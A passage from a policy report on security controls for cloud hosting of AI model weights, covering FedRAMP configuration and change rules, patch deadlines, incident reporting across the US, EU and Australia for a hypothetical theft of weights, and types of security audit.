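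The table compares what AI hosting needs with what the general catalogues contain, mainly SP 800-53, and C5:2026 where it adds something. The catalogues have an entry on nearly every subject. The main thing missing is enough detail for two assessors to check the same thing on an AI cluster.

| Control for AI hosting | In general catalogues? | What they have | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval for handling weights | Yes | Dual authorisation, AC-3(2) | A value in the blank that names operations on weights |
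| Hardware storage for keys | Yes | Protected key storage, SC-28(3) | Application to the accelerator as well as the host |
| Release of keys only after remote attestation | No | Separate controls on keys and on device identity | A rule connecting the two |
| Separation of tenants on accelerators | In part | Partitioning and process isolation, SC-32 and SC-39 | Rules on sharing a chip, clearing its memory and turning on the IOMMU |
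| Hardware limit on outbound data | In part | Prevention of exfiltration, SC-7(10) | The limit itself and a way to calculate it |
| Confidential computing on accelerators | In part | Hardware-enforced separation, SC-49; confidential computing criteria in C5:2026 | Encryption of chip memory and of links between chips |
| Remote attestation of accelerators | In part | Device authentication and boot checks, IA-3 and SI-7(9) | Agreed reference values and minimum firmware versions |
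| Defence against leaks from combined operations | No | Checks on individual programs, SI-7(15) | A proven method for commercial chips |
| Signed firmware | Yes | Protection of boot firmware, SI-7(10) | Explicit coverage of accelerators and management controllers |
| Protection against devices fitted inside servers | In part | Tamper protection and inspection, SR-9 and SR-10 | Specific checks of the connection between processor and memory |
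| Buildings made to intelligence-agency standards | No | Individual controls on entry and radio emissions | Construction rules for a whole AI facility |
| Screening of training data and prompts | In part | Input validation and malicious code protection, SI-10 and SI-3 | Reliable detection, and a clear choice of who does the filtering |
| Verification of model weights | In part | Information integrity and provenance, SI-7 and SR-4 | A way to find backdoors that were there before the first check |
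| Detection of distillation | In part | General system monitoring, SI-4 | Thresholds for suspicious patterns of requests |

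## Configuration and change requirements

An AI host can have the right protections and still leak data because one of them is switched off. The manufacturer may ship it disabled, as with the IOMMU, a memory safeguard, or the customer may leave a folder of training data open to the internet. A system that was secure at its last audit can also undergo what engineers call drift, changing a little every week until it no longer matches what the auditor saw.

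Alchemy Technology Group's *CISA Just Raised the Bar on Cloud Security* (2026), a post from a company that sells help with the problem, describes how drift happens in Microsoft 365 as features and licences change and administrators' privileges expand. Drift doesn't require anyone to be especially careless. On a chip cluster, an engineer might open a network port to debug a training run and forget to close it, or a technician might replace a failed server with one that has older firmware.

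### Secure defaults and configuration guides

The simplest remedy is a secure default, a safe setting that is on when the customer first gets the service. It protects even customers who never open the settings page, while a published configuration guide protects only those who read and follow it.

FedRAMP's *Secure Configuration Guide* (2026), in force since March, requires providers to produce a guide explaining how to set up, use and shut down the top-level administrator accounts that control a customer's whole service. The guide must also explain the security effects of settings that only those accounts can change. FedRAMP recommends but does not require that providers give administrator accounts secure defaults, let customers compare their current settings with the recommended ones, and publish the guide in machine-readable form. Some flexibility makes sense because a default that suits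 one customer can break another's work, but FedRAMP could have required providers to justify each unsafe default.

In April, FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026) reported that 98% of survey respondents knew about the guide requirement and 91% said they already met it. Even with a guide, customers have plenty to do. BeyondTrust's *FedRAMP* (2026), the guide for the security product Insights, tells customers to review logs regularly and give each connection to another system only the permissions it needs.

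An AI host's guide should also cover who can download model weights, who can submit jobs to the cluster, and whether research notebooks can be reached from the internet. If an ordinary user can change one of these settings, FedRAMP's mandatory minimum would not cover it.

### CISA's configuration baselines

A configuration baseline lists the exact settings for one product, whereas the baselines described earlier are sets of controls. SP 800-53's control on configuration settings (CM-6) links the two. It requires an organisation to follow common secure configurations and leaves a blank for specifying which ones.

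In December 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set mandatory configurations for Microsoft 365 in a directive that binds federal civilian agencies but doesn't cover national security systems. *BOD 25-01* explains that badly configured cloud controls had already led to "actual compromises". Agencies first had to list their tenants, meaning their own separate areas within the cloud service, by 21 February 2025 so that they knew which ones to check. They then had until 25 April to install CISA's checking tools and until 20 June to apply every mandatory setting.

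By September 2025, CISA's list had 51 mandatory settings, 20 of them for the login system. For example, agencies must block older login methods, give the most powerful administrator role to two to eight users, and stop anonymous users from starting Teams meetings. Chad Poland, a CISA product manager, praised this level of detail in an interview quoted in *CISA directs agencies to find, fix cloud security misconfigurations* (Doubleday, 2024). Each baseline specifies which setting to change and why, and links the setting to the attack techniques it blocks.

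One of the settings requires that user passwords never expire. Many older security policies require the opposite, so two governments could both adopt CM-6 and still give a provider contradictory instructions.

CISA's tools automatically compare a tenant's settings with the baseline. Agencies either feed the results into CISA's monitoring system or submit them quarterly. An agency can keep a setting that departs from the baseline if a responsible official accepts the risk, but it must explain the departure in its report. This seems better than a rule without exceptions, which would tempt agencies to hide departures.

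The directive was still in force in March 2026, when Alchemy Technology Group advised agencies to install an updated version of the checking tool. Any baseline that CISA fails to update within a year drops off the directive's mandatory list. Agencies therefore don't have to follow outdated advice, but a useful requirement could also lapse because CISA fell behind.

CISA wrote the directive for office software. A similar baseline for an AI cluster might require the IOMMU to be on, set minimum firmware versions and keep management controllers off the public internet. Because those details would change with every generation of chips, an allied catalogue would do better to require a current configuration baseline and name who maintains it than to list the settings itself.

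### Inventories and checks for drift

Providers need an inventory of their own equipment too. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) require them to identify everything likely to handle federal customer data or affect its security. On an AI cluster, that should include the job scheduler and the management controllers, even if neither stores customer data.

The provider then has to check whether those resources still match their approved state. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) recommends that providers look for flaws in anything likely to drift, with checks every month for Class B, every 14 days for Class C and every 7 days for Class D. FedRAMP defines flaws broadly, so if a control no longer works as the provider's records describe, the provider must correct the mismatch as it would fix a software bug.

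Providers may check a sample of effectively identical machines, as long as this doesn't make detection less effective. Sampling works well for finding a bad setting that every server shares, but a random check of 20 servers out of 1,000 has only a 2% chance of including a single server that somebody has tampered with. Remote attestation could help, because each machine can report its own firmware.

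### FedRAMP's rules on changes

Providers also change their services on purpose. They used to need the government's permission for significant changes, which FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) describes as one of the largest historical incentives to build separate government versions of cloud services. Keeping government customers on their own version let providers improve the service for everybody else without waiting for permission.

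FedRAMP now mostly requires notice of significant changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) defines these as changes likely to have a real effect on security or privacy. Routine recurring changes are part of regular operations. Adaptive changes happen less regularly but bring no substantial new risk that needs an in-depth assessment, while transformative changes do bring such a risk. The notice periods and examples below come from FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026).

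| Type of change | Examples | Notice to FedRAMP and customers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches; adding capacity; updating firewall rules | None |
| Adaptive | Swapping a component for a similar one; adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing customer data to new services | Within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Replacing the management software; training AI on federal customer data | Initial plans 30 business days before starting; final plans 10 business days before; an update within 5 business days after finishing; another within 5 business days after completing validation |

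Moving a service to a different certification class falls outside these rules and requires a new assessment.

Suppose a provider runs its chip cluster with Slurm, a job scheduler common in research computing, and wants to move to Kubernetes, which manages software packaged in containers. FedRAMP lists a move to Kubernetes as an example of a transformative change. If the provider plans to start on Monday 10 May 2027, it must send its initial plans, with the likely security effects, by 29 March. Final plans are due by 26 April. If the work finishes on 21 May, the provider must report that by 28 May. If it completes its tests on 4 June, it must send the results, including any new risks and any assessment report, by 11 June. It must also update its user documentation within 30 business days of finishing the move.

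FedRAMP recommends that an outside assessor review the plan beforehand if some security decisions need human judgement. For the new scheduler, the assessor could check whether it keeps tenants apart and who can give it commands.

Smaller changes to the same scheduler would fall under different rules. Upgrading Slurm to a version with known breaking changes would probably be adaptive, and a minor patch would be routine. Providers have an incentive to choose the lighter category because it can save them more than two months of notices. They must record how they classified each change and show FedRAMP the records on request. But customers hear nothing about routine changes, so they have little chance to object if a provider wrongly classifies a change as routine.

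In an emergency, a provider can make even a transformative change immediately and submit the paperwork afterwards. For example, if attackers were using a flaw in the scheduler to take over machines, waiting 30 business days to fix it would let the attack continue.

These rules work poorly with remote attestation. A customer that releases the keys to its model weights only to approved software needs to know in advance when that software will change. A routine firmware patch may require no notice, yet it can change the values that the hardware reports. The customer's check would then fail, and its model might not restart. For confidential computing, a common catalogue should require providers to publish the new values before they install an update.

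FedRAMP's change rules already apply to new 20x certifications. Existing certificate holders must follow them from 1 January 2027, with a grace period that ends on 1 June for Rev5 providers.

### Patch deadlines and flaws found by AI

AI gives providers more flaws to fix and less time to fix them. CISA's June 2026 directive, *BOD 26-04*, warns that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and attacks on unpatched systems. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA also pointed to AI's effect on the number of flaws people are finding.

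CISA's directive has agencies fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and put off the rest. The urgency depends on whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. The directive binds agencies, not their contractors, but FedRAMP has its own rules for cloud providers and decided to bring them into effect earlier.

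Those rules become compulsory on 7 December 2026, nearly six months earlier than planned. FedRAMP (2026) judged that the monthly scans most Rev5 providers had been running were insufficient. Providers that aren't ready can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, which FedRAMP will disclose to all agencies. After that, FedRAMP will revoke it. In November, FedRAMP (2026) announced that it would use a test of providers' security email addresses to collect information on their progress.

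The provider first rates each flaw on the scale in FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), which runs from N0 (extremely unlikely to harm any agency) to N5 (could have a debilitating effect on more than one agency). The provider also decides whether an attacker could plausibly exploit the flaw and whether harmful data from the internet could reach it. A database behind a firewall can still count as reachable if a public website passes text to it.

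The deadlines below are for flaws that are both likely exploitable and reachable from the internet.

| Class | Time to rate the flaw | Then, for N5 | N4 | N3 | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7 days | 4 days | 8 days | 32 days | 96 days |
| C | 5 days | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days | 48 days |
| D | 2 days | 12 hours | 2 days | 8 days | 24 days |

The second period starts once the provider has rated the flaw, so a Class C provider could take seven days to deal with the most serious kind. That is two days longer than the average time Brackett cites for attackers to exploit a newly disclosed flaw. FedRAMP stresses that these are maximum times and that providers should act much faster.

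FedRAMP says only that providers "should" meet the deadlines in the table. A provider can also meet a deadline without installing a patch if it reduces the danger enough to lower the flaw's rating. It must report its work on flaws at least monthly and explain any that are overdue. If it won't fully address a flaw within 192 days, it must list the flaw as "accepted".

This flexibility is useful for AI hosts. Suppose several agencies share a Class C provider's chips, and the provider learns of a flaw like the one behind GPUBreach. If the flaw were rated N5, the provider would have two days to address it. NVIDIA might need weeks to produce a fix, but the provider could move each tenant to its own machine and lower the rating in the meantime. Even when a firmware fix exists, installing it usually requires restarting the machine, and restarting a whole cluster interrupts every training run on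 it.

The system depends on accurate ratings. FedRAMP tells providers that most flaws found by scanners are unlikely to be exploitable, because an attack would need unrealistic circumstances. That may become less true as AI tools get better at combining several minor flaws into a serious attack. FedRAMP partly allows for this. Providers must assume that attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence otherwise, and should consider how each flaw interacts with others. But a Class C provider can take up to 128 days to deal with an N3 flaw that it considers unlikely to be exploitable, so it will need to revisit old ratings as attack tools improve.

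Coalfire's *FedRAMP NTC-0014* reports critics' warning that providers may race to satisfy the automation and reporting requirements without becoming much more secure. Coalfire sells security assessments, so it has an interest in how FedRAMP checks providers. The concern is still reasonable, because providers rate their own flaws and get more time if they choose a milder rating. For example, a Class C provider that rates an N5 flaw as an N3 gets 16 days instead of two. FedRAMP threatens consequences for reckless ratings, but it can act only on those that someone notices.

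### The same duties in C5 and ISO/IEC 27017

Germany's C5 and ISO/IEC 27017, an international guide that adapts general security controls to the cloud, address many of the same topics but set fewer fixed numbers. The table uses C5:2020, which predates C5:2026, and ISO/IEC 27017:2015.

| Duty | C5 | ISO/IEC 27017 |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration advice | The provider gives customers guidelines for configuring and using the service securely | The provider documents critical administrative operations for customers who need this |
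| Hardening | The provider hardens its systems to generally accepted industry standards | Provider and customer harden virtual machines, for example by closing unneeded ports |
| Notice of changes | The provider tells customers the type and scope of a change and what they must do, as their contract provides | The provider describes changes that could harm the service, gives the planned time, and reports when work starts and ends |
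| Flaws | The provider scans at least monthly and sets its own repair times by severity | The provider tells customers how it manages flaws that could affect the service |

A provider that follows FedRAMP's schedule for transformative changes would probably also satisfy C5 and ISO/IEC 27017 on those changes. The reverse isn't true, because neither C5 nor ISO/IEC 27017 sets a number of days' notice. A C5 audit report can show that a provider kept to its own repair times, but an American agency would still have to find out what those times were and decide whether to accept monthly scans, which FedRAMP has just ruled out for its own providers.

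## Incident response and disclosure

After a break-in, the customer depends on the provider for information, because the provider runs the machines and keeps many of the logs. Governments have therefore made rules on how quickly a provider must report an incident and to whom, but they disagree about which events count. This disagreement matters for AI because a thief can copy model weights without interrupting any service or touching any government data.

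### Detecting an intrusion

In 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. Microsoft, whose cloud held the email, calls the group Storm-0558. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* in 2024. The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and should have retired. They used it to forge the tokens that show a user has logged in, and a flaw in Microsoft's software let those tokens open business and government mailboxes too.

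The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June 2023, a rule written by its own security staff flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence, so victims with cheaper licences could not have run the same check. The board recommended that providers include such logs in the basic service, and Microsoft has since opened more of its logs to ordinary customers.

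A company that keeps model weights on a rented cluster can log what its own staff do, but only the provider can record which administrators accessed the underlying machine or how much data left the facility. A control that just requires the provider to keep logs would not help this customer much, because the customer also needs to see the entries that concern its own data, at no extra charge.

### FedRAMP's reporting scale

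Once a provider to US agencies detects an incident, it has to decide whether the incident is reportable. FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* limits the duty to incidents that affect the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data, or are likely to. The provider then rates the likely harm, using a version of the N scale that FedRAMP applies to flaws:

- N1: a minimal effect on one or more agencies.
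- N2: a narrow effect on one or more agencies.
- N3: a disruptive effect on one agency.
- N4: a debilitating effect on one agency, or a disruptive effect on several.
- N5: a debilitating effect on several agencies.

The rating and the provider's certification class together set the deadlines.

| Class | Severity | First report | Updates | Final report, after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | N3, N4, N5 | 6 hours | Every business day | 3 business days |
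| A and B | N1, N2 | 1 business day | Every business day | 3 business days |
| C | N3, N4, N5 | 1 hour | Every 6 hours | 6 hours |
| C | N2 | 24 hours | Every 24 hours | 1 business day |
| C | N1 | 1 business day | Every business day | 1 business day |
| D | N3, N4, N5 | 15 minutes | Every 3 hours | 3 hours |
| D | N2 | 1 hour | Every 6 hours | 6 hours |
| D | N1 | 1 hour | Every 24 hours | 24 hours |

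For Class A, the deadlines for first reports and updates are recommendations. In every class, N3, N4 and N5 have the same deadlines, so a provider doesn't have to work out how many agencies an incident will harm before it sends its first report. A provider that doesn't promptly estimate an incident's severity must treat it as an N5.

The first report describes what the provider knows so far about the incident, its timeline, the agencies probably affected and the recovery plan. Updates add the root cause, the repairs and any indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as internet addresses, that help others look for the same attacker. FedRAMP wants providers to automate as much of this reporting as they can instead of writing emails by hand.

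FedRAMP used to require providers to report every incident within one hour, regardless of severity, and Davis Wright Tremaine note that even a potential loss of confidentiality counted. Most providers were not following those procedures properly, according to FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* (2026). A narrower duty would probably be more useful to agencies if providers complied with it. The new rules apply to existing certificate holders on the same timetable as FedRAMP's rules on changes.

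The 15-minute deadline starts only when the provider has decided that the incident is reportable. FedRAMP requires this decision "promptly" but sets no time limit for it, so a provider could investigate for a day and still report on time. The first report should state when the provider detected the incident and when it finished evaluating it, which makes such delays visible.

### Deadlines in Europe, the United States and Australia

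The NIS2 directive (European Union, 2022) is the EU's main law on incident disclosure in critical sectors, including cloud computing. A provider must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The early warning, which can be short, indicates whether the provider suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries.

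ILR, Luxembourg's regulator, accepts an early warning even when the provider cannot yet tell whether the incident is significant. The authority replies within 24 hours where possible, which could help a neocloud with a small security team. NCSC Ireland's *NIS 2 Incident Notification* says that the authority may inform the public or require the provider to do so.

As in the FedRAMP rules, the NIS2 reporting period starts after an assessment. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), a provider counts as aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has occurred. Providers are also to assess suspicious events promptly under the regulation, including those that a customer or journalist reports.

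The United States has passed a similar law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), but its reporting duties are not yet in force. They would require companies in critical sectors to report an incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA.

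CIRCIA would also require companies to preserve data and records about an incident for at least two years (Cleary Gottlieb, 2024). This matters on an AI cluster, where a provider's quickest repair is often to wipe a machine and give it to the next tenant, which destroys any evidence the attacker left in its memory.

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 gives operators 12 hours to report an incident that materially disrupts essential services, and 72 hours to report one that has a lesser effect on a critical asset, such as a loss of confidentiality. The reports go to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which is both the country's signals intelligence agency and its main cybersecurity agency.

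Companies complain about having to report the same incident several times, and governments have started to respond. In October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that member states had agreed a negotiating position on simpler cyber reporting rules. The European Commission had proposed in 2025 that companies file reports through a single entry point. In the United States, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA around existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Both efforts would simplify reporting within one jurisdiction, but a report to CISA would still not count in Germany or Australia.

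### A theft of model weights in four countries

Suppose an American cloud provider with a Class C certificate operates in the United States, Germany, France and Australia, and has its European headquarters in Germany. A private AI developer keeps its model weights on a storage system that spans all four countries. At 09:00 Berlin time on Monday 1 February 2027, the provider notices that an administrator's account has made an unusually large transfer. By 15:00 the provider is reasonably certain that an intruder has stolen the weights.

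| Who reports | To whom | Which events count | Does this theft count? | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Germany's BSI | Malicious compromise of data that a cloud service stores (NIS2) | Yes | Tuesday, 15:00 |
| Provider | ASD in Australia | Loss of confidentiality of information in a critical asset | Yes, if the storage system mainly serves government or critical infrastructure | Thursday, 15:00 |
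| Provider | FedRAMP and affected US agencies | Likely effect on the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data | No, unless the weights are an agency's data | None; otherwise Monday, 16:00, if N3 or above |
| Provider | CISA | Substantial loss of confidentiality (proposed CIRCIA rule) | Probably | Thursday, 15:00, if the rule is in force by then |
| Developer | The EU's AI Office | Serious security breach, including theft of weights | Yes, if the developer follows the EU's code of practice for the most capable models | Five days after it learns of the theft |
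| Developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | Theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury | No, unless somebody is hurt | None; otherwise within 15 days |

France does not need a separate NIS2 report, because the directive puts a cloud provider under the authority of the country where it has its main EU establishment. BSI would get the fuller notification by Thursday and a final report by 4 March. The EU has thus given its 27 members some of what ITIF wants for a wider group of allies, though it needed a binding law to do so.

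The FedRAMP result is the strangest. The theft easily meets the federal definition of an incident, quoted in FedRAMP's April 2026 proposal, which covers anything that jeopardises the confidentiality of information "without lawful authority". But FedRAMP requires reports only about federal customer data, so an agency that uses the developer's model every day might not be told, even though an attacker with the weights can now study the model at leisure for ways to manipulate it. If the thief had taken a version of the model that the agency had trained itself, the provider would probably have to report the theft within an hour.

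The European Commission's regulation under NIS2 treats the theft of a customer's model weights from a cloud provider as significant because one clause covers any malicious compromise of stored data, with no minimum number of victims. The regulation also lists the theft of trade secrets, and weights are an obvious example, but that clause covers only secrets "of the relevant entity", which here means the provider. It would apply if someone stole Gemini's weights from Google's own cloud, but not if someone stole a customer's weights from a neocloud. If the customer's weights leaked by accident, the clause on malicious compromise would not apply. The leak might then count only if it caused the provider a large enough financial loss, since another clause covers accidental compromises only when they affect more than 5% of a service's EU users or more than a million of them.

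CIRCIA may eventually require the developer to report as well. Cooley's *CISA Opens Notice and Comment Process on CIRCIA Draft Regulations* lists four kinds of substantial incident in the proposed rule. One is unauthorised access to a company's non-public information through a compromise of its cloud provider, which describes this theft. The developer would have to report under CIRCIA only if the final rule covers it and keeps that wording.

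No rule in the table clearly requires the provider to tell the developer that its weights were stolen. NIS2 requires providers to notify customers, where appropriate, of significant incidents likely to harm the provision of the service, but a theft of weights leaves the service running normally. If the intruder also took users' prompts, EU data protection law would probably require the provider to tell its customer about the personal data in them. Otherwise the developer has to rely on its contract. A shared catalogue could close this gap with a single control requiring the provider to notify whoever owns the stolen data, whether or not the service was affected.

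Reporting a theft of model weights can limit the damage, even though it cannot bring the weights back and a thief with a fast connection needs only minutes to copy them. The developer can check whether the intruder left a backdoor in the copy it is still running, and other providers can search their systems for the same attacker.

### Outages

On 19 and 20 October 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, disrupted banks, messaging apps and government websites in many countries. The cause was a software fault, not an attack. According to Amazon, one copy of a program that maintains internet address records ran late and replaced a new set of records with an old one. A second copy then deleted the old set during routine cleanup, which left a widely used database service in Virginia without an address. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but other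 Amazon services depended on that database, and the last of them took about 15 hours to recover.

Under the Commission's NIS2 regulation, an outage is significant if a cloud service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. A partial failure counts if it lasts more than an hour and affects more than 5% of the service's EU users or one million of them, whichever is smaller. An outage like Amazon's in the EU would easily meet the first criterion.

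FedRAMP handles outages separately from the N scale. Davis Wright Tremaine explain that a provider must run a status page that shows agencies whether its core services are working and how they have performed over at least the past 30 days. This is reasonable for short failures, since an agency usually already knows its service is down and doesn't need an email within 15 minutes. But a status page can show a 15-hour failure without explaining it. Amazon published a detailed explanation in October 2025, and it would be sensible for a catalogue to require one after any long outage. Agencies that use AI models for urgent work would want to know whether their backup depends on the same database.

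### Finding the cause and disclosing flaws

Restoring a service usually takes less time than finding out what went wrong. Microsoft said in September 2023 that Storm-0558 had most probably found the signing key in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when it fails. It later found no crash dump that contained the key. Microsoft admitted to the review board in November that its explanation was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until March 2024. When the board published its report, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

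FedRAMP's shortest deadline for a final report is three hours after recovery, and NIS2 allows about a month, or longer if the incident continues. In the Microsoft case, a report on either schedule would have given no cause or a wrong one. Short deadlines are still useful because customers need to know early which accounts and machines to check. But a provider should also have to correct its final report when it learns more, and say plainly when it doesn't know the cause.

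Customers know even less about flaws that providers find and fix in their own systems. A flaw is usually tracked with a CVE identifier, a public number that lets software makers, customers and governments refer to the same problem. In a second brief, published in March 2026, Brackett found that cloud providers do not comprehensively disclose flaws that customers need not fix themselves (Atlantic Council, 2026). The review board had recommended comprehensive disclosure. Microsoft and Google announced in 2024 that they would issue CVE identifiers for critical cloud flaws, but each company decides which flaws are critical.

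A flaw without an identifier cannot appear on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. That list had 1,551 entries in March 2026, while the main US database of published flaws had 339,010 and a growing backlog. A government comparing two providers' security records would therefore see mostly what each had chosen to publish, and the more candid provider might well look worse.

A customer may need to know about a flaw even after its provider has fixed it, so that it can investigate whether anyone could have reached its data before the repair. Providers can reasonably argue that customers gain little from hearing about flaws that no longer exist, and publishing thousands of minor ones could bury the few that matter. Disclosure also matters because providers tend to make similar mistakes, and the Atlantic Council brief found no systematic way to check whether a flaw in one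 cloud exists in another. In July 2025, for instance, researchers at Wiz disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, software that lets packaged programs use GPUs. It affected customers whichever provider they used.

FedRAMP's monthly reports on flaws will give American agencies part of this information, but they don't create a public record or reach allied governments. Brackett recommends that the United States and the United Kingdom first align their own practices, then extend the arrangement to the EU. The brief also calls on Congress to re-establish the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government dissolved in early 2025, and to give it the power to compel evidence. This seems one of the brief's better ideas, because Microsoft corrected its account of Storm-0558 only after the board questioned it repeatedly, and no reporting deadline would have had the same effect.

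### Australia's power to intervene

Most governments only require a company to report an incident and fix it, but Australia's can take over part of the work. If a serious cyber incident threatens critical infrastructure, which can include cloud services, the government can order the operator to act. As a last resort, it can send in the Australian Signals Directorate to do the work, which may include changing software or disconnecting machines. The government can also require operators of the most important systems to install software that reports on those systems.

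ITIF objects that no other country has such powers, "including China". It argues that a company has no clear way to get an independent expert to judge whether an intervention is necessary or technically sound. Government-supplied software could create new weaknesses, and the company might be liable for the damage. Australia also doesn't have to report publicly on how it uses the powers. ITIF warns that authoritarian governments could copy the law and use it to control local providers.

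The government bases its case for intervention on companies that refuse help. Rachel Noble, then head of ASD, described one that would not cooperate with the authorities after an incident took down its nationally important network. Three months later the network went down again. She said companies could avoid intervention if they did what was "right and reasonable" and shared information.

The law also has more safeguards than ITIF's summary suggests. Before ASD can step in, the home affairs minister must conclude that the operator is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident and that no other law would work. The action must be proportionate and technically feasible, and the prime minister and defence minister must agree to it. An authorisation lasts at most 20 days, though the minister can issue another. The law removes the usual statutory route for challenging these decisions in court,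 but a company can still bring a constitutional challenge.

None of those safeguards requires an independent engineer to review an intervention before it happens, so ITIF's technical objection is still a good one, particularly for a large cloud. ASD might run a water company's small network competently for a week, but a cloud provider's own engineers struggle to predict how its systems will interact, as the Amazon outage showed. A mistaken command could also affect customers in other countries who had nothing to do with the incident. Australia could meet much of the criticism by requiring independent technical advice before ASD intervenes in a shared cloud system, and by publishing how often it uses the power.

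### Cooperation as a test of trust

ITIF would prefer that governments find out before an incident which providers will cooperate, so it recommends treating cooperation with national cybersecurity agencies as one sign of a trustworthy cloud company. India already requires providers that serve its government to share information with its national cyber agency.

A government can easily check whether a provider reported past incidents on time, shared indicators of compromise, preserved its logs and corrected its mistakes. The provider's willingness to help is harder to interpret. Microsoft cooperated fully with the review board, which still concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Chinese companies that pass newly found flaws to their government are also cooperating with a national agency, and allied governments count that against them.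 A useful test of cooperation would therefore specify what the provider shares, with whom and under what legal limits.

Companies also need legal protection when they share information. A 2015 US law protects them from some lawsuits when they exchange threat data with the government and one another. It lapsed in September 2025, and Congress extended it only until September 2026. *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that infrastructure associations were still asking Congress to renew it for ten years. If a provider's lawyers advise it to share less while the law is in doubt, the provider would look less cooperative through no fault of its security team.

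## Audits and certifications

Government customers can seldom inspect a cloud provider's data centres or read its code, so they rely on the provider's word or on someone else's checks. Those checks vary widely in how much they prove. Suppose a provider promises that two people must approve any access to a customer's model weights. The provider could truthfully say this rule had been audited if an auditor had read the policy, looked at the setting on one day, examined a sample of last year's approvals, or tried to get in with only one approver.

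### What each kind of check proves

In a self-assessment, the provider answers a questionnaire about its own security. This is cheap and lets customers compare providers, but nobody tests the answers, and a provider that misunderstands its own system will give wrong ones in good faith.

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers the provider's management system, which is how it identifies risks, chooses controls and corrects failures. The auditor interviews staff and looks at some records to see whether the provider follows its own process. For the two-person rule, the auditor would probably ask who is responsible for it and might look at a few approvals. The provider decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a customer should check that it includes the data centre where the customer's weights are stored.

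SOC 2 is an audit standard from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. A Type I report covers the design of a provider's controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers how well they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Germany's C5 has the same two types. A Type I auditor could confirm that the two-person approval setting was on at the end of June. A Type II auditor would also sample approvals from across the period and check that each has two names.

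A Type II report is much stronger evidence, but its strength depends on the auditor's sample. If 10 out of 1,000 approvals lacked a second person, a random sample of 25 would have only about a 22% chance of including any of them. Customers also have to read the report, because an auditor can issue one even after finding that several controls failed.

Under a government authorisation scheme such as FedRAMP, officials review the assessor's work before authorising the provider. They can ask questions the assessor didn't and compare the provider with its competitors.

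The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing products such as firewalls and devices that store encryption keys. A licensed laboratory tests the product against a written list of security claims. At higher levels of evaluation, it also studies the design and source code and tries to break in. This can reveal flaws that no audit of a company would find, but the result applies only to the version and configuration tested, so it doesn't cover later updates. The laboratory also can't tell whether a cloud provider installed the product properly or who has the administrator's password.

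In continuous automated validation, the provider writes programs that test its controls every few days. One program might request a dummy file of weights with only one approval and raise an alarm if the request succeeds. Programs can cover every machine instead of a sample, but a badly written test can miss a broken control for months. Programs also can't check whether the second approver understood the request.

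| Check | Who pays the assessor | What the assessor looks at | How long the result lasts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Nobody; the provider's staff do the work | Whatever the provider chooses | Until the provider updates it | Any error the provider doesn't notice or admit |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Provider | A sample of interviews, records and sites | Three years, with yearly check-ups | Whether a particular control stops attacks |
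| SOC 2 or C5, Type I | Provider | The design of controls on one date | No fixed expiry | Whether the controls work on other days |
| SOC 2 or C5, Type II | Provider | A sample of records from several months | No fixed expiry; customers usually expect a new report every year | Failures outside the sample or after the period |
| FedRAMP certification | Provider; the government pays its own reviewers | Evidence for each control or indicator, with sampling allowed | Continues as long as the provider passes yearly assessments | Whatever the provider doesn't disclose |
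| Common Criteria | Usually the product's maker | One version of one product | Usually up to five years | Later updates and the way the provider runs the product |
| Continuous validation | Provider, for an assessor to review the tests | The tests and how much of the system they cover | Days | Faulty tests, and most failures of human judgement |

### How FedRAMP 20x works

FedRAMP's 20x route makes continuous validation the main evidence for a government certificate. Under the older Rev5 route, a provider writes a description of how it meets each control, and an assessor compares the description with the system. Under 20x, the provider has to show that it achieves certain outcomes, called Key Security Indicators. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 under ten themes.

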